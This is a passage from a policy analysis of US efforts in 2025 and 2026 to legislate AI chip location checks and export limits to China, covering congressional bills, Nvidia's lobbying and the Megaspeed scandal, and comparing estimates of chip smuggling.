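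The House had passed its defence bill on 10 September by 231 votes to 196. That bill left out the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Negotiators from the two chambers therefore had to decide whether to keep the Senate's provision. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported on 20 November that White House officials were asking members to reject it. Prosecutors announced the Florida smuggling case the same day.

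On 3 December, Huang told reporters outside the House Speaker's office in Washington that he was there to "answer questions about AI". Lawmakers had already left the act out, according to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics. Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang successfully lobbied* (2025) reports that Huang called the decision "wise".

The House passed the final bill on 10 December and the Senate a week later. The bill included other measures against China, among them limits on American investment in Chinese technology (Yang, 2025, *US–China Competition Underscores House-Approved NDAA*). Congress was clearly willing to put economic restrictions on China in the defence bill, but not one that both Nvidia and the White House were fighting.

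### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Nine days after Nvidia announced the return of the H20, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which endorsed the idea behind the Chip Security Act but not a mandate. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in the AGORA database of AI policies, directs the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council to work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The aim was to make sure that chips were not in "countries of concern". The plan also proposed closer work with intelligence agencies to find out where buyers were diverting chips, and more checks on users in risky countries, especially those where BIS had no officer.

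The passage was useful to the bill's sponsors, who could now present their proposal as the president's policy, but it committed the administration to very little. Officials only had to "explore" the idea, with no deadline, and could do so by holding a few meetings with Nvidia. Another part of the plan urged the government to export the whole range of American AI technology to friendly countries. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, 'Creative' Enforcement* (2025) notes that some policy experts thought a tracking mandate could push trading partners towards chips without such features, which would work against that goal.

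Still, the plan is good evidence that the White House saw looser sales and better tracking as compatible. A government that wants chips sold widely has a greater need to know where they go.

### Who signed on to the Chip Security Act

A cosponsor is a member of the U.S. Congress who formally adds their name to another member's bill. Congressional records list the date each cosponsor joined.

| Date | House cosponsors | Senate cosponsors | Events since the previous date |
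|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | 7 | 0 | Introduction in both chambers |
| 14 July 2025 | 10 | 3 | London trade talks |
| 22 August 2025 | 21 | 3 | Return of the H20; AI Action Plan; ALX smuggling case |
| 7 November 2025 | 30 | 7 | Senate passage of the GAIN AI Act |
| 17 December 2025 | 32 | 8 | Florida case; Operation Gatekeeper; H200 approval; defeat of the GAIN AI Act |
| 23 June 2026 | 36 | 21 | Super Micro charges; House committee approval |

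House support more than doubled in the six weeks after 14 July. The return of the H20 may have alarmed some members, and the Action Plan may have reassured Republicans that they were not defying the president. The first smuggling case came in August, when eight of the eleven new supporters joined. The sponsors had also just drafted a softer text. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of these caused the increase. Five members joined on 22 August, which looks more like the result of recruiting than five separate reactions to the news. No senator joined between mid-June and 11 September, although senators had read the same news.

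The later smuggling cases had no comparable effect. The bill had 30 House cosponsors on 20 November, when Moolenaar cited the Florida case in its favour (House Select Committee on China, 2025). No other House member joined until 16 December, when two did, eight days after Operation Gatekeeper and the H200 approval. Senator Josh Hawley followed the next day. Only one House member signed on in the month after the Super Micro arrest of 19 March 2026.

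Senate support grew fastest in the spring of 2026. U.S. Congress records show that eleven senators signed on between mid-April and 23 June. Six of them, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, did so in June, when Huizenga was offering the text as an amendment to the next defence bill. Senators seem to have signed on more when the bill had a realistic chance of advancing than when prosecutors announced an arrest.

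Cosponsor counts are a rough measure of support, because signing takes almost no effort and many supporters never do it. In December 2025 the House bill had 32 cosponsors out of 435 members, yet it cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee three months later without a recorded vote against it.

### Which explanation fits the record?

The wish for a trade deal is the best-documented cause of the H20 decision because the officials in charge cited it. It explains the H200 decision less well, because the reported reasoning was mostly about competition with Huawei, although Trump did tell Xi about the decision. Trade could also have been a more direct reason to oppose location checks. The Chip Security Act would have applied to chips that Nvidia sold to China legally, and Beijing was already rejecting the H20 on security grounds. A feature that reported a chip's position to an American company would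 have given Chinese officials another reason to refuse the chip. This is an inference, and no official is known to have made the argument publicly.

Nvidia's access to the White House clearly mattered, but its effect is easy to overstate. Huang met Trump shortly before the H20 reversal, then said, "I don't think I changed his mind", according to Fortune (2025), though he had good reason to play down his influence. Sacks already wanted to sell more American chips abroad for his own strategic reasons, so Nvidia was partly lobbying for a policy he favored anyway. Nvidia also did not get everything it wanted. Trump had said he was open to selling China a weakened Blackwell chip, but key cabinet members opposed it, and Blackwell stayed off limits.

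The GAIN AI Act is a better test of influence because large companies were on both sides. Microsoft and Amazon supported the act, which would have protected their access to chips, but they lost. In the tanker case, divisions within the industry's opposition helped a hardware rule pass, but by then the first Bush administration had come to support double hulls. In 2025 the industry split but the White House did not change sides, which suggests that the president's position mattered more than the split.

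Republicans were divided as well. Banks's office circulated an article about the "rift" that the GAIN AI Act had opened between China hawks and industry leaders (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025)). Eighteen of the 32 House cosponsors of the Chip Security Act that December were Republicans, so the party as a whole did not oppose chip controls. This division allowed the GAIN AI Act to pass the Senate, but it also left the act vulnerable once a few leaders had to choose between the hawks and the president.

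Another possible explanation is that no event in 2025 visibly harmed Americans. This fits the record, but 2025 can't really test it without a harmful event for comparison. The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act may have recognized the problem. They argued less about China's army than about American start-ups waiting "in line behind China's tech giants", as Warren put it. This let them point to harm at home, but Nvidia could dispute that there was a line.

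The mismatch between proposals and decisions explains much of why there was no location requirement. The White House fights in 2025 were about whether Nvidia could sell to China, which a location check would not have settled. Hawks put their main effort into the GAIN AI Act, which was about who could buy chips first. After it failed, they turned to the SAFE Act, which would have written the existing sales limits into law. The Chip Security Act went to the House Rules Committee as a possible amendment less than two weeks before the House passed its defence bill, and it did not get its first committee vote until March 2026. At that point Huizenga said that it "directly supports" the president's Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance. The GAIN AI Act's sponsors could not have said the same, because the White House was trying to stop their bill.

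## What did the Nvidia and Megaspeed affair change?

The Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips during a scandal at Nvidia. Days earlier the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. He returned to the job a week after the rule came out. By 3 December 2026 Nvidia had announced that it would require some foreign customers to use location software, and the last holdout in Congress had agreed to put three chip bills into the defence bill.

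The affair's main effect was probably to weaken opposition to those bills, especially Nvidia's, at the same time of year that a similar bill had failed the year before. It did not create the proposals or most of their support, because congressional leaders had planned since July to add them.

### Megaspeed before the scandal

Megaspeed is a cloud company that split from a Chinese video-game company in 2023 and rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore's police said they were also looking into the company. Nvidia replied that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud of a kind US rules allowed.

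The suspicion covered both smuggling chips to China and renting them to Chinese customers in Southeast Asia, which was mostly legal at the time. Nvidia's visits could not rule out either one, because an inspector who sees a chip in a rack can't tell where it will be next month or who is using it remotely.

The 2025 report did not change White House policy. Two months later, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

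The evidence of smuggling is stronger now, because federal prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case acted partly for Megaspeed. No court has tested that allegation.

### Huang's resignation and return

By 10 November 2026 news organisations were reporting that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters story from that day, says lawmakers and advocates already thought the news made chip legislation more likely to pass. They also pointed to Huang's closeness to the president. Hendrix identifies the suspected agent as Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

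Huang resigned within days. On 17 November the board set up a committee of three directors to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia said its trade compliance staff would report to the committee and to Colette Kress, by then interim chief executive. Nvidia did not mention the scandal in the announcement, but Prickett (2026), in *Nvidia clamps down on export rules*, links the committee to questions about Huang's relationship and the company's compliance.

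Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk, and that Trump claimed credit for it. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* notes that Trump also said he had promised the board that the government would not investigate Huang. If he did, the government's input is weak evidence that an investigation would have found nothing.

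On 19 November, between the resignation and the return, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that the Commerce Department had itself approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. Tencent accounted for 150,000 of them, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

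Despite the approvals, Nvidia had sold no H200s in China by February 2026. Still, the number approved is far larger than the number in any of the smuggling cases, and a location check would have flagged none of the approved chips. The records supported giving Congress a say over licences, which is a different remedy from tracking.

### What Huang admitted and denied

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chair, promised a "quest for facts, not a witch hunt" and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China and asked "why our government let him do that".

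Huang apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He disputes that the former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese asset. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

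| Subject | Allegation | Huang's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct | He had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive | Apology for falling short of company standards |
| Espionage | The former executive had ties to Chinese intelligence | Denial |
| Smuggling | Advanced Nvidia chips have reached China illegally | Admission that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled there |
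| Compliance | Nvidia put profit ahead of national security | Denial; he says the company followed the rules |

Huang's reported admission that smuggling exists matters most for chip governance requirements. A year earlier, Nvidia had dismissed the alleged scheme to smuggle Blackwell chips to DeepSeek as far-fetched. After the admission, Nvidia can no longer argue that there is little to remedy, though it can still argue that tracking is a bad remedy. As reported, Huang did not concede that Megaspeed had smuggled chips or that Nvidia had known about it.

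Senators are still pursuing the matter. On 7 December Scott called for testimony from Nvidia's board and a review of the company's letters to the Commerce Department, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China*. He also accused Megaspeed of helping to smuggle chips. Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the committee on 17 December and that senators have voted to subpoena him if he does not appear.

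### Nvidia's concessions of 30 November

Nvidia announced its new compliance measures a week after Huang's return and the day before he was due to start appearing before Congress. The main measure would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional since 2025.

In the same statement, Nvidia said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery and would apply the new remote-access rule worldwide. It also created a team to deal with the intelligence agencies and the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

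The political content of the statement was more surprising. Nvidia said it supported legislation to give the remote-access rule a firm basis in law, and expressed "confidence in Congress" to set limits, together with the administration, on the types and numbers of chips that companies may sell to China and similar destinations. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that, as recently as September, the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions.

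Nvidia did not, however, endorse the Chip Security Act or either of the other bills by name, and the "appropriate limits" it said Congress should set could mean almost anything. The Fleet Intelligence requirement applies to neoclouds, which rent chips to others, so it misses an important group of buyers. Several of the companies in the smuggling cases claimed to be buying servers for their own use. The requirement does cover customers like Megaspeed.

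The affair very likely explains why Nvidia made the software compulsory when it did. The company had had it for about a year and required it only when its chief executive was about to face hostile senators. Nvidia may also have wanted the software to be approved under the Chip Security Act. If the act passes, Commerce will have to decide which methods of checking a chip's location are good enough, and a tool already in use on more than 100,000 chips is an obvious candidate. If Commerce approved it, Nvidia would supply both the chips and the system that checks on them, even though the scandal was about whether Congress can trust the company.

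### What the three bills would do

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks champions, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

The Blackwell ban departs little from the president's policy, because his administration already does not allow those sales. But it would stop him from changing his mind, and Trump said in 2025 that he was open to selling China a weakened version. The bill would still allow H200 sales case by case, which makes it easier for the White House to accept than the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which could have blocked those sales too by putting American buyers first. The 30-day review could constrain the administration more, depending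 on how it works. If Congress has to pass a joint resolution to stop a licence, as it does to stop an arms sale, the president can veto the resolution.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. According to Faisal, an earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. This is a concession because the machines need regular maintenance, and US officials could grant permission generously or sparingly. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

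The MATCH Act has no tracking provision, but it affects how useful tracking is. Location checks on American chips are a poorer measure of China's computing power if Chinese factories can make their own good chips.

The Chip Security Act is the only one of the three bills that deals with tracking, and its sponsors had softened it well before the scandal. Warren, who backs all three bills, summed it up by saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The 2026 versions require less, because an exporter could satisfy them with a periodic count.

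### Where the defence bill stands

The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026. The very close vote is a poor guide to opinion on chips because that version also contained the SAVE America Act, a disputed measure on voter eligibility (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a Senate text that had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The final version therefore depended heavily on private negotiation between the leaders of the two chambers.

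On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott gave the last consent that congressional leaders needed for the three bills. On 7 December he told Fox News that he was confident the measures could pass that month.

The final text appeared the next day. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives dated 8 December has nine divisions. None has a title about chips or export controls, although the last, "Other Matters", could include them. The leaders' agreement is still the best evidence that the three bills are in the text, and their wording may differ from the versions that lawmakers debated in the summer. That evening the bill did not yet have a number, and it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

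Trump is the main uncertainty. He helped to bring Huang back, and a year earlier his staff had worked to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. But his administration also issued the remote-access rule, which goes further in some ways than anything Congress had passed. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the banking committee, acknowledged that Trump might press Republicans to drop the legislation. Talking Points Memo raised the prospect of a veto-proof majority, which would take two thirds of each chamber. That seems plausible for the defence bill as a whole, which usually passes easily in its final form, and this is why the sponsors wanted their legislation included in it.

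### Support before and after November

If the affair had created support for the bills, we would expect people who opposed them or were indifferent in the summer to have publicly backed them in the autumn. Few of the important figures changed their position in this way.

| Who | Before the affair | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cotton | Introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 | Called the affair "the tip of the iceberg" |
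| Jim Banks | Sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025 | Championed the AI OVERWATCH Act and challenged Huang over Nvidia's lobbying |
| Elizabeth Warren | Sponsored the GAIN AI Act with Banks | Backed all three bills |
| Tim Scott | Had not publicly backed the three bills | Agreed on 3 December to attach them to the defence bill |
| Nvidia | Lobbied to remove or soften the chip provisions | Expressed confidence in Congress to set limits |
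| White House | Opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 | Issued the remote-access rule and helped Huang return |

Cotton, Banks and Warren wanted tighter controls long before Huang's relationship became public. Cotton wrote in November that he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access. His own bill, which dates from May 2025, supports the smuggling part of that claim.

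The plan to use the defence bill also predated the scandal. According to reports in mid-July 2026, all three bills were going into the Senate's version. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy objected to them, with its spokesman, Liu Chang, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The affair fits John Kingdon's account of how laws pass. The proposals and a bill to carry them were ready, and the scandal supplied a problem that suddenly had Washington's attention.

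But a plan to include a measure in the defence bill is weak evidence that it will become law. The GAIN AI Act had got further by the autumn of 2025, when the full Senate had passed it, and negotiators still dropped it after Nvidia and the White House objected. In September 2026 Nvidia was again trying to keep a measure out of the bill. Saying that the affair only sped up something inevitable therefore understates its effect.

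### Did the affair remove an opponent?

The clearest effect is that Nvidia went from lobbying against the provisions to praising Congress's role within about two months. No other event in that period explains the change as well. At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill in 2025, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

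The scandal probably explains more of the change than Nvidia's poorer sales prospects in China do, because it made Nvidia's lobbyists unwelcome in the offices where they had been most effective. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s there, so it has less to lose from a ban than it had in 2025. But it still made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from weaker chips, and the prospect of low sales there did not stop it from lobbying in September.

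The affair's effect on Scott is harder to judge. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that he signalled support "for the first time" on 3 December. His opening statement that day was about security, loyalty and Nvidia's conduct, and it would have been awkward to give that speech while holding up the bills. This is decent evidence that the affair moved him, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Committee chairs often withhold consent until the end of a negotiation to win changes, and someone did win changes to the MATCH Act. The defence bill's timetable would also have forced a decision in December even without the scandal.

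The midterm elections of 3 November may also have mattered. When Cramer promised that senators would "put the screws to these people", he referred to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", apparently expecting Democrats to run the banking committee in the new Congress. A Republican chair who expected that had a good reason to accept the negotiated text in December rather than leave the subject to Warren in January. Because the election and the scandal came within about a week of each other, their effects cannot be cleanly separated.

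The affair also changed how some Republicans dealt with the president. In 2025 Republican leaders gave way when the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. After the scandal, Cotton was prepared to pursue the Nvidia investigation even if it implicated Trump, according to a Political Wire headline from 3 December. Cramer conceded that Republican interest might fade under pressure from Trump, but still predicted that several of the committee's Republicans would work with Warren.

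Some people still opposed the bills. On 17 November, at the height of the scandal, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, published a column urging Congress to pass a "clean" defence bill without provisions that he thought would harm the chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The arguments against the bills were the same as before, but the standing of Nvidia, which had made them most effectively, had changed.

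### How well the bills fit the scandal

A location check cannot prevent an executive's private relationship, so the affair is relevant to the Chip Security Act only through Megaspeed. That connection holds only to the extent that Megaspeed's servers went to China, as prosecutors allege. For any chips that Megaspeed rented to Chinese customers in Southeast Asia, only the remote-access provisions would help.

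Lawmakers have tended to skip over this. On 7 December Scott said that tracking equipment on chips would help show where they are used "and by which companies", in EconoTimes' paraphrase. A location check can show where a chip is but not which company is using it. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act expecting it to show both, some of its supporters will be disappointed the next time a Chinese developer is found to have trained a model in Johor.

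The scandal was also unusual for a focusing event because it had no visible victims. Harm from another Nvidia product was better documented. In August 2026 The New York Times reported that drones Russia had tested in Ukraine, which killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July, used Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that guided them without a human pilot. Nvidia said it did not sell the Jetson line in Russia but that resellers did, according to Talking Points Memo. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would not cover such a device, because the bill applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres.

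## How do supporters and opponents of chip controls read the same events?

By December 2026 few people in the debate still denied that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China. Jensen Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer reported, but he has now told senators that he believes people are smuggling servers into China. Supporters of location checks think the smuggling shows how badly Chinese developers need American chips, and that the government should therefore enforce its limits better. Opponents think it shows that the limits don't work, and that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

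Supporters have the better evidence that good chips are scarce in China. They have much less evidence that location checks would stop smuggling on a large scale. Opponents have not yet shown that tracking would drive away buyers outside China. Both sides cite estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved, but these are too uncertain to settle the argument.

### The case for location checks

The bill's supporters include China hawks, conservative economic groups and AI safety campaigners. In June, FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, published a coalition letter asking Congress for location checks, limits on remote access and a review of chip exports like the one for arms sales. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in August the Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass and Heritage Action asked House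 leaders to keep the three chip bills in the defence bill. Some supporters also have a commercial interest. NBC News reports that GeoComply, which sells location technology, signed a letter backing the Chip Security Act.

Supporters of chip controls begin their argument with Chinese demand for smuggled chips. Smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Supporters argue that buyers would not pay that much if they could get something as good at home. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, makes the most detailed version of the argument. It found that only two of 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built entirely in China by early 2025 had been trained on Chinese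 chips. The CAIS Action Fund adds that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, against Chinese demand for 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20s, though Huawei's output has probably grown since then.

If a lack of chips is holding Chinese developers back, every diverted chip matters, and supporters say enforcement is the weak point. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported schemes, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. An automatic check could help a small staff decide where to look. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that a smuggler could fool a software check, but argues that doing so for the many thousands of chips in a large data centre would be much harder than for a few.

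CNAS also pointed out that, without new legislation, BIS could already require foreign buyers who want to import more chips to prove periodically that the ones they have are not in China. This weakens the claim that the Chip Security Act is necessary, though a later administration could drop a licence condition more easily than a law.

### The case against a mandate

The main opponents are trade associations. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents 80 companies that make chips, software and cloud services. TechNet and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) also oppose the bill. In August 2026, Chalfant listed the White House among the opponents of all three chip bills. Nvidia was also an opponent until its November scandal.

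Opponents can accept that smuggling happens and use it as an argument against the controls. They can argue that if hundreds of thousands of chips get through, the controls make computing more expensive for Chinese developers without denying it to them, while Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would have preferred Nvidia. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) called the surge in Chinese chipmaking "a direct reaction to the U.S. export controls environment". Talking Points Memo notes that Huang has long argued that blocking Nvidia would surrender the market to Chinese rivals.

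Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese makers had 41%, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. The controls must explain part of this fall, because Nvidia could not legally sell its best chips there. But Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, and in 2025 it told companies to avoid the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. The market share figures don't show how much of the fall the controls caused. The fall also has little to do with location checks, which no law had yet required.

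Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue mostly that it would damage trust in American chips. ITI predicted that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free" and that American allies might choose them. In March 2026, ITI's Mike Flynn made the point more carefully in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He called allies' worries about American technology "unfounded", but said a mandate would increase them anyway. Explaining how a timing check works doesn't fully answer this objection, since a nervous buyer may not believe the explanation. SIA (2026) similarly warned of damage to "global trust in American semiconductor technologies".

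TechNet worries more about how foreign governments will react than about how customers will. A country with strict data rules might see a check run from abroad as giving Washington a view into the country's infrastructure, even if no user data left the building, and might respond by requiring local hardware. TechNet wants engineers to agree on technical standards before Congress writes any mechanism into law.

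The two sides nearly agree on BIS's budget. CNAS wanted Congress to raise it from $191 million to $313 million. ITI supported the same $122 million increase, but as an alternative to a tracking mandate.

### Critics who want the controls to work

Some researchers want tight controls but doubt that location checks would help much. In September 2026 CSET concluded that the checks would be affordable, give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they also have serious shortcomings that "have received insufficient attention to date". It favored timing-based checks backed by physical inspections, with companies first trying their own methods and BIS later choosing among them.

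CSET also recommended that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That is a good reason to be cautious about relying on Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes acting before chips leave port. The government would certify distributors, require approved shipping companies, and have shipments tagged at the point of sale. Digital waybills would make shipping papers harder to forge. These steps suit cases like Operation Gatekeeper, where chips were relabelled, better than a check that works only after someone switches the chip on abroad. But the accused supplier in the Florida case was already a licensed distributor, so certification would not always keep out dishonest sellers. CSIS also shares some of the industry's fears, warning in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*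 that chip-level controls brought in too soon could weaken confidence in American products.

Location checks would also miss some buyers. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies have Chinese owners. Their chips can stay in California and still serve a Chinese customer.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, raised a more basic doubt with Transformer in 2025. He said location checks make sense only if the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and that it might soon stop caring. The approval of H200 sales that December partly supported his view, but the remote-access rule of November 2026 suggests the government still cares.

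### How many chips have smugglers moved?

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. By June 2025, it estimated that they had smuggled in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

CNAS reached that figure with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The simulation covered two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order directly from server makers and re-export part of what they buy. CNAS took the number of fronts and the size of their orders from press reports when possible and otherwise guessed.

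CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The CAIS Action Fund nevertheless cites 140,000 chips without a range, which makes the figure seem far more certain than it is.

Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that calculates twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined was 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

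Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. The first starts from indictments and news reports, and works roughly like this:

smuggled chips = reported chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells, then adds an estimate for chips that bypass those sellers. It gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

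The detection rate matters most, but nobody knows it. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%. It based that range partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

The reported cases are uncertain too. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine tenths of which come from Super Micro and Megaspeed. Prosecutors have tied only about a fifth of the Super Micro servers, by value, to shipments to China in particular weeks. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference of about 50,000 chips, which may be in China, but the inventory gap doesn't prove that they are. Epoch AI accounts for both problems by allowing for the true numbers to be lower.

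In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case as separate companies. The December 2026 charges allege that the Super Micro defendants acted partly for Megaspeed. If the same servers are in both figures, the reported total is too high.

A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. The three estimates agree, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its grey-market model on the same CNAS work, so an error in CNAS's assumptions could affect all three.

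Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers who declare false destinations would produce such a gap, but lawful shipments through Hong Kong might too, because the two countries can record them differently. The figures support the view that smuggling is large, but they don't show how many chips were involved.

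Counts from documents are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million from 2023 to 2025. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and it is surely right, since it counted only chips identified in available records.

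Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give the highest recent figure in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They say restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. That is roughly a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. The conversion is crude because newer chips do more work per watt, but the result falls within Epoch AI's range.

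### Large or small compared with what?

The same estimate can sound alarming or modest depending on what it is compared with. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch thinks amounted to about 466,000 actual chips.

| Compared with | Size of the smuggled supply |
|---|---|
| The world's AI computing power | About 3% |
| China's total AI computing power | About a third |
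| China's legal H20 imports up to April 2025, by calculating speed | About three times as much |
| The same H20 imports, by number of chips | About a third as many |

The two H20 comparisons support opposite conclusions because of how Nvidia designed the chip. An H20 calculates at about 15% of an H100's speed, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally equal 220,000 H100s by that measure. But the measure understates how useful the H20 is for running trained models. CNAS therefore estimated smuggled chips' share of the computing power China acquired in 2024 separately for training models and for running them. Its median estimates were about 10% for training and 6% for running.

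The share of China's total computing power that came from smuggled chips is the most useful measure for judging whether better enforcement would slow Chinese AI. That share is still very uncertain, with Epoch AI's range running from about a fifth to more than half. A supporter can fairly say that even a fifth is worth stopping, but only the top of the range supports the claim that smuggled chips provided "most of China's computing power".

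Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Location checks would address only the smuggled chips.

Smuggling also depends on what is legal. Epoch AI estimates that it roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, and attributes some of the rise to tighter controls. More than $1 billion in chips reportedly entered China illegally in the three months after Washington restricted the H20, and grey-market demand seemed to weaken when the government relented. Opponents can reasonably say that bans increase smuggling. But allowing the sales would also give China more chips in total, so a fall in smuggling would not by itself show that a looser policy was working. The 879,000 chips the Commerce Department approved for Chinese companies in six months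 were nearly twice Epoch AI's count of chips smuggled in two years, though not all of the approvals led to sales.

### China's inquiry into the H20

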